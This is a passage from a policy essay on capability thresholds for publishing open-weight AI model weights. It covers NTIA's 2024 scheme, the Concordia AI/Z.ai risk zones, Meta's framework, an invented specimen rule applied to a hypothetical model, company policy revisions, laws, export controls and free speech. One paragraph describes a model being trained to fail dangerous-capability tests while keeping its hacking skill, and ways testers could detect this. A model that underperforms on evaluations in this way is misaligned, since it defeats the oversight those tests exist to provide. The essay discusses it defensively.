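| Training compute | 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act | developers know it early | smaller models catch up |
| Measured capability | OpenAI's "High" level for hacking | close to the actual danger | depends on the test, and ability is not harm |
| Estimated risk | a limit on expected yearly damage | allows for likelihood, severity and type of release | most of the inputs are guesses |
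| Observed harm | a restriction after an attack of a given size | hard to dispute | comes too late for the model involved |

A sensible system would use compute to choose which models to test and capability to decide which to release. Risk estimates are rough, but they can help set the capability threshold.

### The American scheme of 2024

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (July 2024) contained the first full design for a system of thresholds for open weights. Biden's order had asked for advice on the subject, and the agency collected 332 public comments before publishing the report. It concluded that the evidence did not show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be.

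NTIA therefore wanted the government to keep a list of possible risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk, officials would choose at least one indicator, a threshold for it and a set of possible responses. An indicator could be technical, such as whether an AI agent can manipulate systems outside itself. It could also be social, such as how many people use a system, or how easily someone can buy a material needed for a weapon. Officials would also track benefits that affected the decision.

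For example, one risk is that open-weight models help criminals shut down hospitals' computers. The indicator could be how often the best closed model succeeds in attacking a simulated hospital's computers, and the threshold could be one success in ten attempts. The prepared responses might include paying for urgent repairs to hospital systems, asking websites not to distribute certain models, and restricting the weights of any model that reaches that threshold. These details are invented, but they follow NTIA's structure.

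The scheme relies on closed models reaching the threshold before open ones, which gives early warning. NTIA called this lag the "policymaking runway". For hacking, it was four to seven months in July 2026. Few legislatures can pass a law that quickly, so a government would need to have a response ready, and the legal power to use it, before a closed model crossed the threshold.

NTIA described possible responses ranging from a complete ban on distributing a model to measures that didn't restrict the weights, such as controls on dangerous materials. It wanted significant evidence of risk before any restriction on weights, because restrictions would burden people who use and build open models. It also warned that the effectiveness of American restrictions would depend heavily on other countries' cooperation.

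Officials still had to choose the thresholds, and when an indicator crossed one, the government only had to consider acting. NTIA also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks.

President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, as Özcan and colleagues note. The order had also provided for government collection of developers' safety-test results, which would have supplied some of the scheme's evidence. CAISI continues part of the monitoring by testing open-weight models and comparing them with closed ones. But the government does not seem to have published a list of risks, thresholds and responses, and its 2026 decisions about Anthropic's models and Chinese weights do not appear to have followed one.

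### Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 deals with a question NTIA left open, which is how a threshold should differ between hosted and open models. Tse and colleagues take their basic lines from a general framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines are early warnings that call for more precautions. To adapt them to open weights, Tse and colleagues consider four things:

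- the deployment environment: where people use the model, for what, and under whose supervision
- the threat source: who or what could cause harm, including criminals, careless users and the model's own faults
- the enabling capability: what a well-resourced group could get the model to do by training it further
- societal resilience: how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it

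The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and a model crosses the threshold when that risk exceeds what the society can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable in one country but not in another. People can download published weights anywhere, so a developer would have to consider the least prepared countries its model might harm.

Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse a model into four groups. Ordinary users rely on tricks and tools that others have published. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on one machine, and professional teams can retrain it fully. Well-resourced actors have money, data and computers comparable to a model developer's. Publishing the weights gives the model to all four groups.

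If a hosted model and a downloadable one get the same score on a hacking test, the downloadable one is more dangerous, because its developer cannot control who uses it and a capable group can train it to exceed that score. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should therefore count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of measured ability than a hosted one. They add that this level could rise again if people use open models to improve their defences.

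They do not say how much lower the line should be, and they recommend judging all four factors together instead of testing each separately. This is reasonable, because resilience and hacking skill have no common unit. But it means that two careful developers could assess the same model and reach opposite decisions.

That judgement places the model in the green, yellow or red zone.

| Zone | Which models belong in it | What the developer does |
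|---|---|---|
| Green | remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from modified versions | publishes the weights, with basic safety practices, documentation and a channel for reports of problems |
| Yellow | risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take precautions | releases in stages, limits access to vetted or approved users, or hosts the model while considering whether to publish |
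| Red | the model crosses a red line | suspends or postpones release until a new evaluation |

If a model is discovered to belong in the red zone only after its weights are published, other people have to limit the damage, for example by repairing software or screening DNA orders. Most of the precautions that make a yellow-zone model tolerable depend on controlling access to it, so the risk rises again when the developer publishes the weights. Before publishing them, the developer should be able to show that something has changed, such as better defences or new evidence about the model.

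Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 was weak on this point. Tse and colleagues write that the company published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations, but its two-week timetable did not depend on the results.

Another provision would have developers test a model again after any important change to its training, design, tools or form of release. This is a useful rule, given how much Z.ai's later training improved GLM-5.3's hacking. A further provision would base the amount of testing on how the model compares with the best closed ones. A model ahead of them would need an outside audit and the most intensive evaluation, while one well behind would need only light checks. But a dangerous model could then qualify for lighter checks simply because closed models had improved.

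### Meta, Thinking Machines and Berkeley

The April 2026 version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets a numerical limit, which most such documents lack. Meta first gives a model simple hacking puzzles, each with a single target and few defences, and allows ten attempts at each. If the success rate stays below 75% in every category of puzzle, Meta rates the model's hacking risk in this part of the assessment as "moderate or lower". This limit is stricter than it looks, because a model that solves a puzzle 13% of the time on a single attempt has about a 75% chance (1 − 0.87¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten.

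A model that reaches 75% in any category counts as "high" risk until it has taken harder tests. Meta confirms the rating if, for instance, the model takes over a realistic company network without setting off any alarms. Meta must then add safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" before releasing the model.

When Meta is considering publishing a model's weights, it also trains the model further in dangerous subjects as a worst-case test. Few safeguards survive retraining, so a "high" rating should rule out open release in nearly every case. The February 2025 version of Meta's framework gave the instruction for that rating as "Do not release", which the 2026 version changed to "Deploy with mitigations".

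The new version is also stricter in that a model now reaches the "high" level if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, whereas the main standard had been whether it would "uniquely enable" one. Meta also promises to report on the risks of each leading model it releases, and to provide an update if a hosted model becomes open. That promise would apply to Muse Spark 1.2, since Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported in August that Meta planned to publish its weights. These reports would improve on 2025, when, according to Özcan and colleagues, Meta published its most advanced models without a public assessment against its own framework.

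Under Meta's framework, its chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk decides whether to release a model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by Deepika Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, argues against leaving such decisions to companies alone. It cites a survey in which between 51% and 78% of experts wanted third parties to set thresholds.

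Raman and colleagues give their most specific advice on the safety margin. They advise developers who plan to publish a model's weights to set the threshold well below the level of a human expert, for example halfway there. They also suggest comparing the threshold with the upper end of the confidence interval, the range of values that fit the test results, instead of with the average. They would set firm thresholds earlier for biological weapons than for hacking, because defences against biological weapons take longer to build.

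The American company Thinking Machines Lab pays more attention to the conditions around a release. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) proposes thorough safety tests and research into whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence. It also proposes preparing society through staged releases and support for defenders, which resembles the resilience factor in Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework. Commitments like these guide a developer's work, but they become a threshold only when somebody also states which test result would stop a release and how ready defenders must be.

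### A specimen rule

The following illustrative rule combines parts of these proposals, and all its numbers are invented. A model's "score" here means the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate.

| Part | Specimen rule |
|---|---|
| Capability | taking over a defended company network without an expert's help |
| Test | outside testers remove the model's refusals, spend $1 million training it to hack, and run it at least 100 times on unpublished simulated networks |
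| Safety margin | the danger line is a score of 20%, but the developer may publish freely only if the score is below 10% |
| Substitutes | from 10% to 20%, the developer may still publish if anyone can already download a model that does as well after the same training and costs about as much to run |
| Response | in all other cases, the developer may offer monitored hosted access, with early access for vetted defenders, but may not publish the weights for four months |
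| Who decides | a panel of government testers, independent security researchers and open-source developers, which publishes its reasons within 30 days |
| What reopens the decision | a comparable open-weight model, a large fall in running costs, evidence that defenders have installed the important fixes, or new training methods that would raise the score |
| Expiry | each restriction ends after four months unless the panel finds new evidence for renewing it; the rule itself ends after a year, with up to three months' extension while the panel replaces it |

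The exception for substitutes stops at 20% so that a series of small increases cannot carry open-weight models past the danger line. The drawback is that a developer might have to withhold a model scoring 21% even though foreign developers had already published something similar. At the end of the four months, the panel would have to decide whether the restriction was protecting anybody.

The panel could publish its reasons in the form of the memorandum that Commey recommends in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. In it, the panel would name the period the decision covers and the groups it affects, and estimate each group's chances of getting the capability with and without the restriction. The panel would also give the evidence behind those estimates, so that a later panel could see which had been wrong.

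### A hypothetical model

Suppose a company wants to publish a new model called Heron. With its refusals in place, Heron takes over the simulated networks in one attempt out of 100. After the testers retrain it, it succeeds in eight out of 100. Heron's score is the upper end of the confidence interval for that result, about 15%.

The observed rate of 8% is below the 10% line, so the model might pass with more attempts. Raman and colleagues recommend a larger sample here. The testers run Heron another 300 times and end up with 40 successes in 400 attempts, which raises the observed rate to 10% and lowers the score to about 13%. At the $46 to $85 per attempt that the British institute reported in July 2026, all 400 attempts would cost about $18,000 to $34,000, far less than the retraining.

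Heron is between the two lines, so the panel looks for substitutes. The best downloadable model scores only 6% after the same training. The panel therefore restricts Heron's weights from 1 March. Customers can use the hosted model, and selected hospitals and software companies use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

In late April a foreign company publishes a model that scores 14% and costs about as much to run. This reopens the decision. The panel confirms the result and lets Heron's developer publish the weights in mid-May, six weeks early. If no rival had appeared, the restriction would have ended on 1 July unless the panel had found new evidence for extending it.

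If the threshold had been 15% instead of 10%, the developer could have published Heron as soon as testing finished. No calculation proves that 10% is right. But it was chosen before anyone knew which company's model it would affect, so the developer could not raise it to release Heron, and a competitor or an official could not lower it to keep Heron closed.

### Where written thresholds fail

Numerical thresholds become outdated quickly. Early in 2025, Raman and colleagues suggested setting the threshold halfway to human-expert performance. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in the test of practical know-how OpenAI ran for gpt-oss that August, the best open and closed models scored within five percentage points of the estimated score for human experts. Applied to that test, a halfway rule would have stopped the release of the leading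 open-weight models within months of being proposed. Stopping their release might have been the right decision, or the test might have been too easy.

One alternative is to base the threshold on the pace of improvement instead of a fixed score. For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose measuring the normal rate of progress and looking for a model that breaks the trend. This kind of threshold should stay useful for longer, but it gives no warning if models become dangerous at a steady pace.

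An expiry date forces somebody to update the numbers, who may use the opportunity to weaken them. A panel could discourage this by applying both the old and the new rule to several recent models and publishing the results. If the new rule would have allowed a model that the old one blocked, anyone could see this and ask why.

Developers also train their models to do well on tests. In this case, a company that knows the simulated networks could instead teach its model to fail on them while leaving its hacking skill otherwise intact. Outside testers should uncover a superficial change by retraining the model, and keeping the tests secret makes cheating harder. Meta keeps some of its own tests from the teams that train its models. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the tests. The panel could let a second group of testers repeat the work, and publish each set of networks when it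 stops using them. Raman and colleagues want thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model had crossed one.

A developer can sometimes avoid a threshold without changing the model. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the 2025 version of Meta's framework, points out that Meta could avoid its rule for stopping development by narrowing the "proposed deployment context" in which it judged the risk. The 2026 version still uses that phrase in its definition of critical risk. The specimen rule is harder to avoid this way because it tests for what attackers could do with the weights, regardless of the developer's intended use.

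The more precisely a rule describes a danger, the fewer other dangers it covers. Heron's developer could pass the hacking test with a model that helps people design a biological virus, because the specimen rule covers only company networks. Even a system with a separate rule for each known danger would miss the unknown ones. Meta's framework covers only catastrophes that would be sudden or irreversible, and only if the company can describe a plausible way they could happen. It leaves harms that build up gradually to other procedures.

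A vaguely worded threshold covers more dangers but makes it harder to decide whether a model crosses it. Meta, for example, defines "substantially contribute" as being a "material factor". A developer eager to publish can argue that its model is not a material factor in any harm, while one that wants to keep a profitable model closed can use the same definition to claim that the model is dangerous.

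The specimen rule could include a short emergency power for unforeseen dangers. If testers found a serious danger that no threshold covered, the panel could delay publication for 30 days, once for each model. It would have to describe the danger publicly, in general terms if the details would help attackers, and use the time to write a threshold for it. If the panel did not agree on one in that time, the developer could publish. This is risky because a release cannot be reversed, but without a time limit the panel could keep any model closed by failing to agree.

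## What would make a threshold hold when it becomes costly?

A company that sets its own threshold can change it, and has the most reason to do so when its best model is about to cross it. Governments can change their rules too. The rule that kept the imaginary model Heron closed would therefore need more than good intentions to hold. Most of the evidence on whether such rules hold comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their best models closed but have had written thresholds for years.

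### Companies that moved their own lines

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had gone through nine versions by July 2026. In the first, from September 2023, the company named levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each would require. It also committed to pausing development, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Anthropic relaxed some commitments shortly before they would have applied. In March 2025, two months before it first switched on its third level of safeguards, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level by the time it developed models at the level below. In May, it decided that the third level need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Its reason was that the main danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a trick to defeat the guardrails was more likely to cause this than theft. The argument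 is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when the commitment was not about to apply.

The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic now plans to adopt some safeguards whatever its rivals do, and recommends a stricter set to the whole industry without promising to follow it alone. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests no longer gave clear results. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were out before the trials finished. Governments had also been slow to act, and some safeguards the old policy called for might be impossible for one company to build. Semafor reported that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

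*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, concludes that Anthropic has given up hard barriers to release and now relies on arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic. But its author appreciates Anthropic's honesty and thinks breaking a commitment openly is better than breaking it silently later. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so anyone who took the commitment to pause as binding was relying on a promise the board could remove.

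Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained, in which case Anthropic will match their precautions. Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is close behind, which is probably the most likely situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

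In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework saying it may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions should prevent OpenAI from weakening its requirements in secret, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

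Open-weight models make such a clause easy to trigger, because others can usually remove an open model's safeguards, so almost any dangerous open release would count as one without comparable safeguards. If the company responds by loosening the filters on a hosted model, it can tighten them again later, but it cannot take back weights it has published.

### Publication and outside audits

Publishing a threshold makes it more embarrassing to move. Anthropic keeps a public log of its changes. Without it, people outside the company would have struggled to notice the change about insiders. But publication works only through reputation, and a company may accept some bad publicity for a very profitable model.

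Outside auditors can check things the public can't see, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised and reported the results accurately. Anthropic commissions such a review about once a year, but the reviewers judge whether it followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. It also requires outside experts to review its risk reports in some circumstances. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to represent the public interest in the company's decisions. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers, which makes it harder for managers to pick friendly ones.

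An auditor who finds a problem in a hosted model after launch can still get the company to withdraw it, but released weights can't be recalled. An audit of an open-weight model therefore has to finish before release, and the company has to have agreed in advance to wait for the result.

### Laws that hold a company to its own framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and its penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

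The Californian law turns a company's voluntary promise into a legal duty, but it does not penalise the company for relaxing its threshold. A company that makes a significant change to its framework only has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalties for breaking a threshold are also small. If publishing a model early would earn a company $50 million, a $1 million fine would not stop it.

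A company also has reason to promise less once it can be fined for breaking a promise. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on how the company's practices meet the Californian and European rules, explains that its older Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic likewise has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its scaling policy. Keeping a legal document separate makes sense because the laws use their own definitions and thresholds. But if a court enforced only the compliance documents, the most demanding promises would remain voluntary. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring every framework to name the test results that would stop the company from publishing a model's weights.

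These state laws may not last. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* describes a December 2025 executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The next month, the department announced a task force to do so.

### Licences to publish

Under a licensing system, a developer could not publish a model's weights until officials approved. This is the most direct way to make a threshold hold, because it stops a release instead of punishing it afterwards. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* also describes a milder version, in which the law would require developers to widen access in stages. NTIA warns that restrictions could slow safety research and push investment and talent into more permissive countries, though restricting only a narrow class of models would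 do less damage.

A licence binds the developer, but officials can still change the threshold. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the Trump administration's arrangements in October as de facto licensing under an unpublished framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered. A developer cannot plan around a threshold it has never seen, and if officials relaxed it for a favoured company, nobody else would find out.

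Agencies are also slow. If officials must consult the public, give reasons and hear appeals, the model may no longer be among the most capable by the time they decide. A deadline helps, but the law must then specify whether a missed deadline means approval or refusal. Approval seems right for most models, but it would be reckless for one that has failed a safety test for biological weapons.

*Responsibility follows control*, an essay on who should carry which duties, accepts that a government might sometimes have to block a release. It would allow this only if there were extraordinary evidence and if safeguards in products and rules on their use could not prevent a serious danger in time.

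### Export controls and hosting platforms

Khawam argues in Lawfare that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The weights themselves are a poor one. American export rules generally exclude information that is already public. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) write that they believe China's support for open weights takes advantage of this lack of legal tools. A developer that wanted to keep a model from foreigners would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded it. According to an article in Just Security, these checks would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse.

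Chips are easier to control than software. Mishcon de Reya points out that chips are scarce and physically traceable, while software costs almost nothing to copy. Dario Amodei supports chip controls in his July post for Anthropic, partly because they hamper the training of dangerous models in places American law can't reach. But chip controls hold back all of a country's AI, including harmless models, and they do nothing about models that already exist.

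Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) would abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims and focus instead on the firms that give people access to models. This approach is more promising for large models than for small ones. A cloud company that runs a model as big as Kimi K3.1 Pro can check its customers, look for signs of an attack and close accounts. But Alibaba's Qwen model with 27 billion weights takes up only about 14 gigabytes when heavily compressed, so it can run on a good home computer, where no company can supervise it.

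Sites that distribute model files can delay a download until testers have finished, or remove versions whose makers advertise that they have stripped out the refusals. These steps may stop casual attackers, whom withholding affects most according to Daniel Commey's figures, although determined attackers will find another copy. Requiring sites to take them is therefore still worthwhile, provided that the requirement applies to named files and does not make a site liable for everything its users upload.

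| Mechanism | Before the weights are public | After the weights are public | How the threshold could still give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | shows what the company promised | shows that it broke the promise | the company revises it |
| Outside audit | can reveal a false or missing test | informs decisions about the next model | the company ignores the findings or chooses a lenient auditor |
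| Penalty for breaking a framework | makes a breach more expensive | punishes the company | the fine is too small, or the framework promises little |
| Licence | can stop the release | can only punish an unlicensed release | officials relax the conditions |
| Export control | can hold back chips and unpublished weights | can hold back chips for running the model | smugglers evade it, or officials reverse it |
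| Platform duty | can delay distribution | can remove files and stop large-scale use | users turn to other sites or their own computers |

### When another country publishes a comparable model

None of these mechanisms binds a developer abroad. As Hedlin pointed out, most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so an American rule against publishing weights would still leave attackers many capable models to use.

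The rule would still place its full burden on American developers. According to another Just Security article, shutting down American open-weight development probably would not slow China's. Foreign businesses that wanted to run their own models would lose one source of them. American developers could then point to the Chinese model and ask for relief from the rule. The same pressure led OpenAI to write its clause about rivals.

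This argument depends on the assumption that other countries will not restrict their own developers. After the American government had imposed and lifted its controls on Fable 5, Lawfare published an article disputing the belief that American rules would only help a China with none of its own. China already regulates AI, although mainly for other purposes, such as controlling content.

Beijing may also soon restrict what its companies publish. In August, Cheung and Wang judged that it was moving towards tiered limits like those officials had discussed with companies that summer, with a security review for advanced models. In October it announced draft export controls, which CNAS (2026), a research centre in Washington, sees as a possible shift in Beijing's long support for open weights. If these plans take effect, there would be fewer foreign substitutes for models restricted under an American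 threshold. But China could relax these restrictions whenever it wanted more influence abroad.

### Acting alone, or only if others do

A country can sensibly act alone when its developers are well ahead, because its restriction then gains roughly the time others need to catch up. It can also act alone against a danger so grave that even a short delay justifies the restriction. In other cases it may do better to promise to withhold a class of models only for as long as other countries do.

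An invented example shows when that could work. Countries A and B each have a developer with an equally dangerous model. If only one country allows publication, it gains 5 points from added users and influence. If both do, each gains 2. Once either model is public, each country loses 8 points from the harm, and a second release adds no more harm.

| | B withholds | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −8, B gets −3 |
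| A publishes | A gets −3, B gets −8 | A gets −6, B gets −6 |

If B withholds, A does best to withhold too, because publishing would leave it worse off by 3. If B publishes, A does best to publish, since it suffers the harm anyway. Each country therefore wants to do what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, A should withhold if it is more than 40% confident that B will, so the two governments need mutual confidence more than penalties.

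If the harm to each country is only 4, A gains 1 by publishing alone. If B publishes, A loses 2 by publishing too and 4 by not publishing. Publishing is therefore better for each country whatever the other does, so both publish and end up worse off than if neither had. An agreement not to publish would then need a penalty, such as a loss of trade or access to chips.

Biological weapons are probably closer to the first case, since a pandemic would not stay in one country. This is one reason to take seriously Amodei's suggestion that China might cooperate against them. Hacking may be closer to the second, because a government can hope that most of the victims will be in other countries.

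Breaches would be easy to spot, because anyone can see published weights. But by then the other country could respond only with trade measures or with its own later models. Each additional country able to build such a model would also make an agreement more fragile. If ten countries were each 95% likely to keep their word, independently, the chance that all of them would do so would be only about 60%.

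### Common tests and better defences

Governments that promise to withhold dangerous models need to agree on which models are dangerous. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that every sufficiently capable model, American or Chinese, should have to pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control before its developer can offer it in the United States. It argues that China could hardly object in principle, since it already screens foreign models. Ideally, a neutral international agency would do the testing, and all governments would accept its results.

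Market access is a strong incentive for a company that sells a service, but a weaker one for a company that gives its weights away, since people can download them without a sale. The tests also have to come before release. By August, the American government's testing centre, CAISI, had published five reports on Chinese open-weight models, according to CNAS (2026). CAISI could download published weights without permission, but results obtained that way come too late to keep a model private.

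Earlier testing would require Chinese and American developers to let foreign officials near their unpublished weights, and both would fear theft. They could instead run an agreed set of tests on their own computers with foreign observers present. Choosing a neutral agency would also be difficult. In July, 29 countries set up a World AI Cooperation Organization with its headquarters in Shanghai, the Atlantic Council reports. Washington probably wouldn't trust a tester based there, just as Beijing probably wouldn't trust CAISI.

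Better defences don't require anyone's agreement. Özcan and colleagues list preparing society, along with technical safeguards and new standards, among the ways to make open-weight models safer. Mishcon de Reya compares the task to cryptography, where engineers design systems to withstand an attacker who already knows the algorithm. Defences built this way still work after a company revises its framework, a foreign developer publishes weights or a thief steals them. They are least adequate for biology, where they take years to build. They also need steady funding, which a government can cut as easily as a company can lower a threshold.

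### Countries that rely on other people's models

Most countries have no leading AI developer, so they have little say in where thresholds are set. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October 2026, treats China's draft controls as a matter of AI sovereignty, which broadly means a country's ability to use and govern AI without depending on a foreign power. According to Sharma, Chinese companies give away their weights and sell the products around them. A country that had built its public services on Chinese models could lose access to new ones if Beijing restricted their release. Countries that relied on hosted American models saw in June how quickly Washington could interrupt them.

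Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* discusses a "third stack", a set of AI systems independent of both the United States and China and built on open-source models and varied hardware. The stack would be viable only if a group of middle powers agreed on common standards and pooled their buying power. Even then, the group would need a continuing supply of good open models, so it would have to pay to train them itself or depend on the goodwill of others who do.

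For these countries, how a government imposes a restriction may matter as much as the restriction itself. They could ask for advance notice, continued access for hospitals and cyber defenders, and a published review date. The US and Chinese governments would give up little by agreeing, and other countries would have less reason to help people evade the rules. Dependent countries also benefit from some restrictions, because an attacker can use a published model against them too, and many of them have weaker defences than the country that released it.

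### Free speech

American courts may strike down a threshold that a legislature has written into law. Some of the people who advised NTIA thought that the First Amendment's protection of speech covers publishing weights. The Abundance Institute compared weights to compiled software, which communicates information to a computer. Paradis (2024) argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* that courts should apply their most demanding test. He draws on a Supreme Court case in which a majority held that the traditional protection of editors' judgement extends to social media companies deciding which posts to show.

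Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, replies that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. No human reads them to learn what the developer thinks. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* similarly argues that a model's answers may express opinions that nobody at the company holds. It does not claim that every AI law would be consistent with the First Amendment.

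Rozenshtein's distinction is persuasive for a model that can carry out cyberattacks, because the government is worried about what the model does. It is less persuasive if officials object to what a model says about politics. A law has a better chance in court if it applies based on a model's measured ability to cause serious physical or financial harm, regardless of the opinions the model expresses, and gives the developer a quick appeal. Even so, Thorlin (2026) finds in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

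A law that requires companies to publish information, rather than restricting their weights, could still be challenged in court. Courts used to be fairly lenient about laws that make businesses disclose facts. According to Lawfare, that became less certain after 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a Californian law on what crisis pregnancy centres had to tell people. A developer could use the Court's reasoning against a duty to publish its safety framework.

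### Copies that people already have

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask whether a government could implement a ban on open-weight models. It could enforce a ban against large companies, which keep records and fear lawsuits. To enforce the ban against everyone else, the government would have to search private computers for files that anyone can rename. The people most willing to hide copies would include those the government was worried about.

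Supporters of a ban can reply that governments often pass laws they can only partly enforce, and that making a model harder to find and run still stops some misuse. This is true of the largest models. But a ban on models already in circulation would take them from honest users first, so it needs better evidence than a decision not to publish the next model does. Brookings adds that banning Chinese models would invite retaliation from other countries.

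### Rules that suit the biggest companies

Safety rules can also protect established companies from competition, because a large company can pay for tests and lawyers that a small open-weight developer can't afford. Anthropic came under suspicion in July because it had never published a model's weights and was the only major developer that did not sign the industry letter defending open models. In *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accused the company of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good.

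Mishcon de Reya calls Anthropic's plan to exempt less capable models the right structure but doesn't think AI laboratories should set the thresholds alone. A small developer whose model crosses the threshold would still need help, and public money for the tests would remove most of its disadvantage.

The danger of capture does not justify exempting open models. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks like everyone else. Companies that profit from open weights, such as Nvidia, also have their own interests, and many of them signed the July letter. A panel that sets thresholds should therefore include both open-weight developers and their closed competitors, and neither group should have enough votes to change a threshold without support from independent members.
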